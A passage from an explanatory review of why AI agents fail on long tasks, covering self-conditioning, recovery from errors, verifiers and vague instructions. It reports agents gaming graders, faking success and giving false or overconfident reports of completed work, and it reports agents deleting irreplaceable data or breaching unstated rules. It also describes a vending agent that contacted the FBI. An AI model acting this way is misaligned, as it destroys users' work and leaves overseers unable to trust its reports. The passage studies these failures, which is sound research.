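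The decline might have come from the growing amount of text, or the models might have been influenced by their own mistakes. To separate the two causes, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when every earlier answer was correct, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

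Very large models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct, so size largely solved the problem of length. But they too got worse when the record contained errors, as the second version of LeCun's argument predicts. A model trained to continue text in the most likely way may continue a record full of mistakes by making more.

The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 that reason before they answer. At turn 100, these were about as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its own attempts succeed, may have made the models aim for the right answer rather than a likely continuation. They also suggest that the effect may have disappeared because the models start their reasoning afresh each turn, and that reasoning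 did not refer back to earlier answers. Reinforcement learning also exposes a model to its own mistakes, so it supplies some of the experience that LeCun's supporter thought would never be available.

Removing old turns from the record also helped the models that did not reason. Asking models to check their earlier work gave mixed results, partly because the checks used up space and partly because they contained arithmetic mistakes.

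Reasoning also let models do far more additions in one go. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add even a handful of numbers from the list, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on it, managed more than 100. Among the leading models of 2025, GPT-5 could do 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the simple formula held, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps.

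Sinha and colleagues tested models on adding numbers, which is much easier than running a web shop, and they say that doing well on this task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. An agent also can't always ignore its earlier work. If it has stored prices in the wrong unit, every later file that uses them will be wrong, however carefully it reasons about each one. In failed runs that other researchers had annotated, Sinha and colleagues found something like self-conditioning in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on simulated household tasks. These are rough estimates, because they had to judge from short descriptions whether an agent was repeating its own mistakes.

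### Where longer tasks break down

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthened realistic tasks in a controlled way, either by inserting steps that no agent could skip or by joining several tasks into one. They defined a task's length as the smallest number of useful actions needed to complete it, so an agent's detours did not count. Finding and buying headphones under $200, for example, takes eight actions. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 attempted the lengthened tasks in four settings: websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

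If every subtask had the same independent 80% chance of success, the chance of completing the whole task would fall from 80% with one subtask to 64% with two, 51% with three and 41% with four. Wang and colleagues instead report that success rates held steady or declined gently at first, then collapsed. The collapse came after very few additions on websites and with the robots, and later in operating systems and databases. The number of steps alone therefore predicts little, because the same number can be easy in one setting and impossible in another.

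This result may not contradict Hamilton's, even though a sudden collapse means that the hazard rate rises with length. Hamilton's curve compares different tasks, while Wang and colleagues extended the same ones, and the extra steps also gave the agent more goals and conditions to keep track of. They tested two models at only a few lengths, so their results cannot establish the general shape of the curve. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict how reliable agents will be on long tasks.

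Wang and colleagues also used a language model to classify why the runs failed. They attribute 72.5% of failures to what happened during the run, such as bad plans, misread instructions and the effects of earlier mistakes, and the rest to limits of the agent's design, including its memory. On 40 runs, the model's classifications agreed well with a human expert's (0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), while two human experts agreed less well with each other (0.61). The categories also overlap, so the exact shares mean little.

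Two examples show how errors can build up over a long task. In one, an agent analysing a database creates an intermediate table but doesn't exclude deleted records. Every later calculation uses that table, so all the totals are too high, even though each later step is correct. In the other, a user tells the agent never to touch the payments data. Much later, while cleaning up, the agent proposes deleting part of the payments tables. The instruction is still in the text the model receives, but it no longer affects the model's actions.

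Wang and colleagues conclude that stronger models alone are unlikely to solve these problems, and recommend better methods for planning, checking and memory. Their experiment only weakly supports the claim about stronger models, because it didn't follow successive generations of models, and GPT-5-mini is a small version of a model from 2025.

### Derailments in Vending-Bench

Some long runs fail even though no single step is difficult. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested agents on running a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day, and had to order products by email, stock the machine, set prices and collect the money. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages.

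Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average net worth of $2,218 at the end, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But in its worst run it sold nothing and finished with $476. The second-best model, o3-mini, made money in four of its five runs and sold nothing in the fifth. Each model had at least one run that went badly wrong. The person made only one attempt, which can't show how much people's results vary.

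The trouble often began when a supplier emailed a delivery date and the agent tried to stock the machine on the morning of that date, wrongly assuming the goods had arrived. The attempt produced an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but some agents never tried again. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet announced that it was closing the business, and when the daily $2 fee continued, it wrote to the FBI to report a cybercrime. In its worst run, o3-mini began describing its actions instead of calling the tools, and continued for about 1,300 messages.

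Sudden failures are consistent with the simple formula, because if any step can be fatal, runs will end abruptly and at unpredictable times. But on Vending-Bench the original error was easy to repair, and the agents made it fatal by how they responded. Either a lower error rate or a better response to errors would have helped.

Backlund and Petersson found little evidence that the agents failed because they ran out of memory, although each could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, plus any notes it chose to look up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's memory was full after 51 simulated days on average, but its sales stopped after 102. Claude 3.5 Haiku's sales stopped after 8 days, long before its memory was full. Across nine models, the correlation between when memory filled up and when sales stopped was only 0.167. GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one. Chen and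 colleagues distinguish between how many steps a task takes and how much text a model can handle at once, and in this experiment the number of steps seems to have mattered more.

Nine averages are not much evidence, though, and they only cover when the memory was full, not what it contained. Once a run had gone wrong, the agent's recent history consisted mostly of complaints, failed actions and announcements that the business was dead. Self-conditioning would explain why the next message was usually similar, but Backlund and Petersson did not test this by editing the history, as Sinha and colleagues did.

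The models in this experiment are also about two years old. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark of the same kind, reports that Andon Labs, the company behind the experiment, has since released Vending-Bench 2, which covers a simulated year, and a version in which several agents compete.

Even among the old models, a few derailed runs recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote that its business had failed and spent hundreds of messages doing nothing useful, at one point asking to search for cat videos. It then reread a delivery email and noticed that the date was after its failed attempt to stock the machine. It had the machine restocked and made some sales.

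## Whether agents notice and repair their own mistakes

Gemini 2.0 Flash rescued its vending-machine business by finding a mistake it had made hundreds of messages earlier. On a long task, repairs like this can matter more than accuracy on individual steps. Suppose an agent makes an error with probability e at each of n steps, repairs a share r of its errors immediately, and fails if any error remains. Then:

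P(success) = (1 − e(1 − r))^n

The table applies this to an agent with a 2% error rate on a 200-step task.

| Errors caught and repaired | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8% |
| Half | 13% |
| Nine in ten | 67% |
| 99 in 100 | 96% |

An agent that never repaired its mistakes would need an error rate of 0.2%, ten times lower, to have a 67% chance of success. But repairs help this much only if the agent leaves its correct work alone. If it caught nine errors in ten but also spoiled 1% of its correct steps by trying to fix them, its chance of success would be about 9%.

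### After the first mistake

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,518 recorded runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* to see how often agents recover from their mistakes. Of these runs, 1,851 came from Terminal-Bench, which the researchers count as computer use because agents work through a command line. Another 565 came from versions of SWE-bench, where agents fix reported problems in real software, and 102 came from BixBench, where they analyse biological data. Nearly all the runs used models from 2025, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers released 1,423 of the annotated runs as a benchmark called TRAVERSE.

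Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled their disagreements. A step counted as a mistake only if the agent committed to something that changed the state of the work, so reading the wrong file did not count. The decision also had to be wrong given what the agent knew at the time and lead away from any path that could still solve the task. For example, sending an amount in euros would be a mistake if the web-shop agent had read that the payment provider expects cents, but might not be if nothing it had seen mentioned the unit.

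The annotators found a first mistake in 1,122 runs. The agent recovered and solved the task in 30.5% of them. In 38.5%, its written reasoning never acknowledged the mistake, according to a language model that read the runs. Agents that did notice had usually just received an error message. When nothing was visibly broken, agents caught the mistake in only about one run in seven. These percentages exclude another 588 runs that failed without a single decisive mistake, 43% of all failures.

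One wrong step often followed another. In software work, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. On Terminal-Bench, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Earlier errors may make later ones more likely (self-conditioning), but hard tasks could also produce several errors in a row even if none caused the next.

These figures also mean that a software agent's next step after a wrong one is correct about 60% of the time, but a correct step doesn't necessarily fix the earlier mistake. An agent that has deleted the shop's orders can write a correct confirmation page without restoring them. In about 84% of the failed runs on the two larger benchmarks, the last step looked correct, so someone who checked only the end of the run would have seen nothing wrong.

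Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and pointless repetitions, were the most common mistakes overall, but an agent's first mistake was more often an error of reasoning or planning. Faulty actions made up 45% of all mistakes and 24% of first mistakes, while reasoning and planning errors made up 35% of all mistakes and 46% of first ones. For example, if the web-shop agent chooses a payment library that doesn't work with the shop's software, its next twenty commands might fail. The record would then contain twenty faulty actions caused by one planning error, and correcting the commands' syntax wouldn't help. Language models classified these mistakes, and two of them agreed reasonably well on the broad categories but poorly on the 78 detailed types.

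### Why noticing is not enough

Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases, yet still solved 72% of the tasks on which they made a mistake. Agents on Terminal-Bench usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks on which they made one. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback. In software work, tests show when something is wrong and whether a repair worked. The web-shop agent can keep changing its code until a test order charges 20 euros, without identifying the wrong assumption it made forty steps earlier. If it realises that it has misconfigured the server that sends order confirmations but can't check whether customers receive them, it can't tell which attempted repair worked.

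Within each field, noticing a mistake made almost no difference to recovery. Software agents recovered about three quarters of the time whether or not they had noticed the mistake. On Terminal-Bench, agents recovered in 18% of the runs in which they noticed and 16% of those in which they didn't. Prompting an agent to admit its mistakes may therefore achieve little unless the agent can also test a repair.

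The comparison doesn't prove that feedback is the cause. The two benchmarks contain different tasks, and mistakes in Terminal-Bench may be harder to repair for other reasons. A command line also returns many error messages. Rahman and colleagues call their findings on recovery and on differences between fields directional, and their manuscript still has placeholders for some of this analysis. The overall recovery rate of 30.5% depends on the mix of tasks. About three quarters of the runs with a first mistake came from Terminal-Bench, and a collection with more software work would have produced a higher rate.

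### Passing runs and false reports

Some agents did serious damage and still passed. One ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The deletion destroyed weeks of computation, but the benchmark counted the task as solved. Other agents faked success by writing placeholder solutions, simulating a finished run or forging a passing check. They did this most often in open-ended scientific tasks, where no automatic check could expose the fake.

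Such destruction was rare. The safety audit found 65 unsafe actions in the whole collection, three quarters of them irreversible. Between 3 and 14 solved runs, at most about 1%, included an irreversible, destructive action, depending on which language model judged them. But none of the 65 actions was necessary for the task, and in 97% of cases the agent acknowledged no risk. A search for dangerous commands would have missed 77% of the unsafe actions, because whether a deletion is harmful depends on what the files were for.

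An agent's own account of its work is often wrong too. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from the real programming sessions in SWE-chat and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them, 69% overstated success. In one case, an agent added code to create missing database tables and said that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent's code had discarded every command it was supposed to run, because each one began with a comment.

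These reports don't show that the agents intended to deceive anyone. The database agent had changed the code but had not checked whether the change worked. Asking an agent to confirm its work doesn't necessarily make it check, either. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 sessions, describes a developer who asked an agent to verify a task again, item by item. The agent replied that all ten parts were complete. The developer then tried the feature and found that it needed a column the database didn't have.

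Agents' admissions of failure seem more trustworthy than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which programming agents build or improve other agents, the record contradicted nine final reports that claimed completion, but none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. A supervisor can therefore usually believe an agent that reports a failure, but should ask for evidence when it says the job is done. In the cases Yang and colleagues traced, dealing with an unfaithful report took an average of 4.3 further user messages and almost 13 minutes of agent time.

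Agents are also overconfident when asked directly how likely they are to succeed. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that some agents that succeeded on 22% of tasks predicted a success rate of 77%. Predictions made before starting work tended to distinguish successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, though the difference wasn't always significant. Asking the agent to look for bugs, instead of asking whether it had succeeded, produced the most accurate estimates. *ResearchGym* (2026) reports that one research agent called its setup "strong" without running a comparison. The setup averaged about 17 points, compared with 3,395 for the standard method.

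### Reflection and outside signals

An agent can look for mistakes by rereading its work or by checking it against something external, such as a test, a bank balance or another person's calculation. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) showed how much this difference mattered for the models of the time. Each model answered a question, then reviewed its answer and answered again up to twice. In one version, the model decided for itself whether to change its answer. In the other, the researchers checked each answer against the answer key and stopped as soon as it was right.

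| Model and questions | First answer | After reflection alone | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Reflection without the answer key lowered every score in the table. On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time, and its changes more often made a right answer wrong than a wrong answer right. With the key, the model revised only wrong answers, so it couldn't spoil right ones. It also got another guess whenever it was wrong, which could raise its score even if it had learned nothing from its review. Huang and colleagues point out that the gains reported in some earlier work depended on such a key, but people who already have the answers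 don't need the model.

They also tested whether copies of a model could correct one another by debating. With nine answers per problem in total, debate raised GPT-3.5's score on the mathematics problems from 76.7% to 83.0%. Choosing the most common of nine separate answers raised it to 88.2%. Most of the benefit of debate therefore seemed to come from having several attempts to compare.

Training models to reason has partly changed this. The reasoning models that Sinha and colleagues tested were no longer harmed by wrong answers in the record, but this shows only that they resisted old errors, not that they found or repaired them. Researchers now also train self-correction directly. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) first trains a model to prefer correct steps, then trains it to flag a wrong step and write a corrected one. It uses two stages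 because a model that can't yet judge individual steps well may flag correct ones and make them worse.

Reasoning in separate steps can also help models find and fix their mistakes. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models look for the first faulty step and start again from the last correct one. Across eight models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, this fixed more answers than it spoiled, without the models being given the correct answers. Other self-correction systems can spoil more answers than they fix, according to the same paper.

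Stronger models aren't necessarily better at correcting the mistakes they make. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that weaker models, including GPT-3.5, corrected their errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger DeepSeek model. The paper suggests that stronger models make "deeper" errors. Selection may explain some of the difference, since a strong model gets the easy problems right the first time, so its remaining errors are mostly on hard ones.

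Chen and colleagues still concluded in a July 2026 survey that reflection doesn't reliably improve reasoning without an outside signal. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) likewise cites evidence that models struggle to recognise their own mistakes, especially in complex reasoning. Training has therefore weakened the 2023 result without overturning it. Most evidence of improvement also comes from self-contained problems with known answers, which are much easier to recheck than a sixty-step change to a web shop.

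### Tests and proof checkers

The simplest remedy is to give the agent tests to run while it works, as the agents that ported Bun had. But a test checks only what its writer thought to include. If the owner's rule is to refund returned goods with store credit, but the agent believes the shop refunds the customer's card, it will write a test that expects a card refund, and the incorrect code will pass.

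*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tests agents on 69 long tasks, each with 5 to 15 stages. Each stage is a large request, such as moving a programming-language interpreter from one version to the next. The agent builds on its own earlier code at each stage, and hidden tests grade the result. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of nine models, completed all stages of a task in 18.5% of attempts. Agents that failed often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations.

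An agent can also pass a test without doing the work. While strengthening their graders against cheating, Zeng and colleagues found that a fake test runner could report every test as passing. They also found that returning stored answers to repeated inputs made a cryptographic function appear 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the legitimate reference solution. They now run the graded code without permission to change the score and vary the inputs on every timed call.

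Faulty tests can also reject correct code. In 2024, OpenAI had people review a sample of SWE-bench tasks, and they flagged 61% for tests that might reject valid solutions. An agent that trusts such a test may damage correct code while trying to repair it, as GPT-3.5 did to correct answers when it reflected on them.

A proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical proof written in a formal language, gives a stricter signal. It rejects a proof with a gap, however convincing the proof sounds. Programmers can use such tools to prove, for example, that the shop's software never refunds more than a customer paid. The proof covers every possible order, whereas tests cover only the orders someone tried. But a person or an agent must first state the property formally, and a proof about card refunds wouldn't show that the owner wanted store credit. A proof also can't establish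 that a checkout feels trustworthy.

### Verifiers trained to find mistakes

When no suitable test exists, another model can review the agent's work, but general-purpose models are not yet good at finding where a long run went wrong. Rahman and colleagues gave six of them the TRAVERSE runs and asked them to find the step containing the first mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on software runs, at 26.8%, and GPT-5.5 did best on Terminal-Bench, at 32.3%. Claude Opus 4.6 found the exact step in only 7.2% of failed software runs.

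The models were better at judging whether a run had failed at all, but they made opposite kinds of error. On software runs, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the failures, but about two in five of the runs it flagged were fine. Opus 4.6 caught only 32% of the failures, so someone who relied on it would accept most of the faulty work.

The researchers then trained Scout, a small model with 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 runs in which every step had a label. Scout first learned from written analyses that matched the labels, then wrote its own and was rewarded for correct verdicts. Most steps in a run are correct, so a verifier that approves everything can seem accurate. The reward on failed runs therefore multiplies the share of correct steps that Scout accepts by the share of wrong steps it catches, so approving every step makes that part of the reward zero.

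Rahman and colleagues tested Scout as the verifier in best-of-N selection, in which an agent attempts a task N times and the verifier picks the attempt most likely to be right. On Terminal-Bench, with five attempts per task, this raised success from 81.8% for a single attempt to 90.2%. The gains were smaller on SWE-bench Verified, from 75.6% to 78.0% with about three attempts, and on BixBench, which covers a field absent from Scout's training, from 50.1% to 53.2% with sixteen attempts. A poor verifier can lower success: when Gemini 3.0 Flash chose among the same Terminal-Bench attempts, the rate fell slightly below that of a single attempt, to 80.9%.

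The largest gain is on the benchmark most similar to Scout's training data, and it amounts to seven or eight of 89 tasks. Selection also can't help when every attempt fails, as GPT-6 Astra's three attempts did on a quarter of ShellBench tasks. It works only if the user can discard the rejected attempts, which rules out jobs such as issuing refunds. Rahman and colleagues suggest using a verifier to stop an agent at its first mistake, before the damage spreads, but they tested Scout only on finished runs.

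Clear instructions can also make a general-purpose model a better verifier. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which has GPT-6 Astra split an agent's report into individual claims and compare each with the record of what the agent did. FaithDetector scored 93% on macro-F1, which balances missed problems against false alarms. That was about 13 points higher than the same model scored when simply asked whether the report contained unfaithful claims. Both versions could read the full record, so the improvement came from telling the model what to check. This task is easier than finding a hidden mistake in a plan, though, because the verifier has specific claims to check.

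### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that corrected errors without tests or a trained verifier while solving the Tower of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 moves, or 1,048,575.

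MAKER made separate calls to a small, inexpensive model, GPT-4.1 mini, for every move. Each call gave the model a strategy for the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. MAKER accepted an answer once it led every other answer by three votes. It discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, because these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. MAKER completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

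Suppose each vote is right with independent probability p, all wrong votes go to the same alternative, and the winner needs a lead of k votes. The chance that the vote selects the right move is then:

P(right move) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

With an error rate of 1% per vote, a lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of completing the whole puzzle, and a lead of four gives about 99%. Without voting, the chance would be practically zero. Meyerson and colleagues show that the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task needs just a few more votes per step. A fixed error rate per model call therefore need not ruin a long task.

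The formula works only if a wrong answer is unlikely to win repeatedly. This condition nearly held on the Tower of Hanoi. In two independent runs across 10,000 sampled moves, GPT-4.1 mini never got the same move wrong twice. Even so, one move in the full puzzle needed 18 rounds of voting.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found a puzzle on which this kind of voting fails. In Checkers Jumping, a player swaps two groups of n pieces on a line by sliding and jumping them. The model again received the winning strategy and made each move separately. It was almost always right on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few, so more votes only confirmed the wrong answer. With 13 pieces on each side, the puzzle takes just 195 moves, yet OpenAI's o4-mini never solved it by voting on isolated moves.

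Pushkin and Abbé's remedy, also called LEAD, restores some of the model's context. When the votes on a move disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the one before it, and the system compares what these predictions imply for the disputed move. A bad move may lead to a contradiction a few moves later, which gives the model a chance to correct it. With LEAD, o4-mini solved the 13-piece puzzle in 76% of runs. Pushkin and Abbé also found that different models mostly got different moves wrong, so combining models might prevent some errors that repeated votes from one model can't.

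Both puzzles had advantages that the web-shop job lacks. The researchers supplied the strategy and had already divided the work into single moves. A short description of the position contained everything the model needed to know. Each move had one right answer, so the system could count votes by checking whether answers matched exactly. The steps in the Tower of Hanoi were also about equally easy, and the researchers could measure the error rate beforehand because they knew the solution.

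An agent adding card payment has to work out the steps itself, and may find halfway through that it needs different ones. Its next action can depend on hundreds of files, and it would learn little from counting identical answers, because five programmers could write five different checkouts that all work. Meyerson and colleagues leave this kind of planning to future work. In preliminary experiments, they had agents also vote on how to divide a problem. The results were promising for multiplying large numbers, where any proposed answer is still easy to check.

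## What the instruction leaves out

Five programmers could write five working checkouts, and the owner of the web shop might like only one of them. Tests and proof checkers can't identify that one, because her one-sentence instruction doesn't specify which design she wants. Her task is underspecified, meaning the instruction leaves out information needed to decide what counts as done. Such tasks are the basis of an argument that people would have to steer even an agent that never made a mistake. An instruction rarely determines the whole result, and people often learn what they want only by seeing a draft.

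### Two jobs for a flawless agent

Suppose the shop now has investors, and the owner tells a flawless agent to "make the report suitable for the board". The next day a customer returns a coat and wants her 80 euros back on her card. The shop's policy is store credit, but she says an employee promised her the money in an earlier conversation. In both jobs, the agent may lack several things it needs.

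| What is missing | Board report | Refund | What would supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact the agent could look up | The length of earlier reports | A promise made in the shop's online chat | A search |
| A fact only a person holds | A director's plan to resign | A promise made by phone | A question |
| A preference nobody has formed yet | Whether to open with the poor spring sales | Whether promises by temporary staff bind the shop | A draft, or a real case |
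| Authority to decide | Whether the board may see individual salaries | An exception to the refund policy | Permission |

A flawless agent would find everything a search can find, but not the owner's private facts. She could include those in her instruction if she foresaw which ones would matter, but that would only move her input to the start of the job.

An agent can sometimes finish a task even when the user hasn't yet formed a preference, because it can guess what the user will want. An assistant who has prepared ten board reports with the owner may correctly predict that she will want the poor sales on the first page. If she accepts the first draft, the assistant has finished the job without further guidance, even though the instruction was vague and she had no opinion beforehand. When a wrong guess would waste a lot of work, the agent can show her an outline before it writes forty pages.

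Even if the agent is certain that the owner would allow the refund, it lacks the authority to grant it, because the decision is hers. But she can delegate that decision. A single rule that lets the agent honour any written promise of up to 100 euros could cover hundreds of refunds. Some human input would therefore still be needed, but this doesn't mean that people must give it during the task or that they must give much of it.

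### Removing details from the brief

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured how much performance programming agents regain by asking about missing details. They took 500 software problems that human reviewers had judged clear enough to solve and had GPT-4o reduce each to a vague summary. Agents worked from the full description, the summary alone, or the summary with a simulated user who had the full description and could answer questions.

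All six models did significantly better when they had to ask questions than with the summary alone, but significantly worse than with the full description. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full descriptions, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%. The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first, then asked about what they couldn't find there. Sonnet 4 learned nearly as much from about four questions per problem as Qwen 3 Coder did from six. Qwen solved slightly fewer problems when the user had told it which files to change, because it searched for them again anyway.

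In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed one or two details from tasks in three benchmarks. On MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 solved every original task at least once in three attempts. It solved 47% with details missing, and 78% when it could also question a simulated user. The researchers had kept only tasks that Opus 4.5 and two other models could solve, and half of the altered versions were ones their test agents had always failed. The size of the drop therefore can't show how often vague instructions cause failures in ordinary work.

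Opus 4.5 lost 53 percentage points when the instruction left out details, and regained 31 by asking a simulated user for them. The user was willing to supply the details, so most of the remaining 22-point loss probably came from questions the agent didn't ask or answers it didn't use well.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared different kinds of missing information. They ran five models in four harnesses on 48 tasks, and blurred or removed the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints (such as what the agent may access or change). The table shows averages across all models and harnesses.

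| Information in the task | Work completed | Constraints respected | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Some agents that lacked a goal sensibly stopped to ask for one, but nobody answered, so their work counted as incomplete. If every agent that asked had then done as well as it did with complete information, the success rate without a goal would have been about 37% instead of 12.5%.

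When the instructions left out the constraints, agents finished as often as before but nearly always did something the full instructions prohibited, such as opening protected information. Many employers have never written down all their rules, and the agents seldom asked about them, so failing an agent for breaking an unstated rule is less harsh than it may seem. Answering the questions they did ask would have raised their estimated success rate only from zero to 3%.

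The refund could go wrong in the same way. An agent that can't find the promise has a reason to stop and ask, but one that doesn't know it needs permission could pay without asking. Asking better questions might not prevent this, because the agent sees nothing to ask about. The owner could have the harness block card refunds until she approves them, just as a harness could have blocked the deletion of Summer Yue's email.

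### Knowing when to ask

An agent that asked about everything would rarely guess wrong, but it would save its user little work. Vijayvargiya and colleagues therefore also tested whether agents could tell complete descriptions from vague ones. When they told Claude Sonnet 4 only that it could ask questions, it failed to ask about 44% of the vague descriptions and asked needlessly about 8% of the complete ones. When they told it that questions were critical to success, these rates fell to 18% and 3%. Qwen 3 Coder never asked under any prompt, while Llama 3.1 asked about nearly everything when encouraged to ask.

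Newer models also differ in how often they ask questions and how much they benefit. On software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, Pu and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of attempts and raised its success rate from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of attempts and gained nothing, though it had started at 79%. A language model reviewed 280 attempts in which GPT-5.2 had asked something and classed 38% of them as asking for too much clarification.

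Agents can take into account how disruptive an interruption would be. Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting beside it, waiting to help, or that the user was a busy executive. It asked 266 questions over 300 attempts in the first case and 124 in the second. The extra questions increased the gain in partial progress from 17 to 26 points. But *Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that performance on underspecified software tasks often levels off or declines as agents ask more questions.

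Agents may notice a missing detail more easily than a vague one. Pu and colleagues found that phrases such as "the file" often led agents to make confident wrong assumptions, whereas leaving a detail out completely could prompt them to ask a question. In AM-Bench, agents did worse with no goal (12.5%) than with an ambiguous one (25%). But if their questions are answered, they are estimated to do better with no goal (37%) than with an ambiguous one (32%).

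Models that do well on fully specified tasks don't necessarily do well when information is missing. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates of the five models when AM-Bench tasks were fully specified, but ranked fourth and fifth when information was vague or missing. How often agents asked for clarification also depended on the harness: they asked in 27% of the underspecified runs in NullClaw, compared with 9 to 11% in the other three harnesses. Anthropic's finding that Claude Code pauses more often on complex tasks may therefore not apply to the same model in another product.

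### The same information in pieces

An answer helps only if the agent can fit it into work it has already started. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by giving models the same information either all at once or over several messages. Their 2025 preprint includes an arithmetic problem about Jay, who needs 60 snowballs and makes 20 an hour, but loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long until Jay is ready, then adds the other facts one message at a time. A model that answers before it learns about the melting will get three hours, and must then correct this to five.

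The researchers simulated more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models, on tasks that included writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. Scores fell by an average of 39% when the information arrived in pieces. When the models received all the pieces in a single message, they kept 95% of their original performance, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The scoring even favoured the split conversations, because a model could answer after each message and the researchers counted its best attempt.

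Each model had ten conversations about every problem, so the researchers could separate two kinds of decline. They defined aptitude as a model's score in its good runs, at the 90th percentile, and unreliability as the gap between that score and the 10th percentile. Aptitude fell by about 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. GPT-4.1's score dropped from 82 to 71 in good runs and from 68 to 24 in bad runs. It could often still do the work, but whether it succeeded depended much more on chance.

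Models tended to answer too early, fill gaps with assumptions, and then rely on their own wrong answers. Sinha and colleagues found a similar effect, self-conditioning, in long additions. Reasoning removed the effect there, but in this study the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, declined about as much as the others. Their replies were longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

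Repeating the information helped only partly. In the preprint, GPT-4o averaged 59% on four kinds of task when the facts came in pieces, 77% when the user then restated them all in a last message, and 91% when the same list began a new conversation. The model had every fact in the last two cases, so the earlier failed attempts seem to have lowered the score. Laban and colleagues recommend having the model collect all the requirements into a single instruction, then starting a new conversation with it. A harness could do this automatically.

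### Repeats on newer models

Laban's team later tested models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%, and some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming. SWE-INTERACT found a similar problem in agents with tools, with the best models' success rates falling by about half when a user revealed the requirements gradually.

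Other tests suggest that the problem isn't inherent in conversation. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) studied models that retrieve documents to answer questions. Most became less accurate when the question came in pieces, but at least one model kept nearly all its performance. For some retrieval methods, combining the messages into one question eliminated the loss in accuracy.

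Real users change their requests as well as add to them. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) simulated users who revised details or switched to a different request midway, and accuracy fell by up to about 30% compared with a single complete request. On software tasks, agents such as GPT-5.1 often used up their limit of 100 tool calls before finishing. Revisions can also break work that was already correct. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) followed six older models, including GPT-4o, through eight rounds of changes to a program. Depending on the model, 40 to 73% of the programs lost some behaviour that had worked before, and later rounds rarely restored it.

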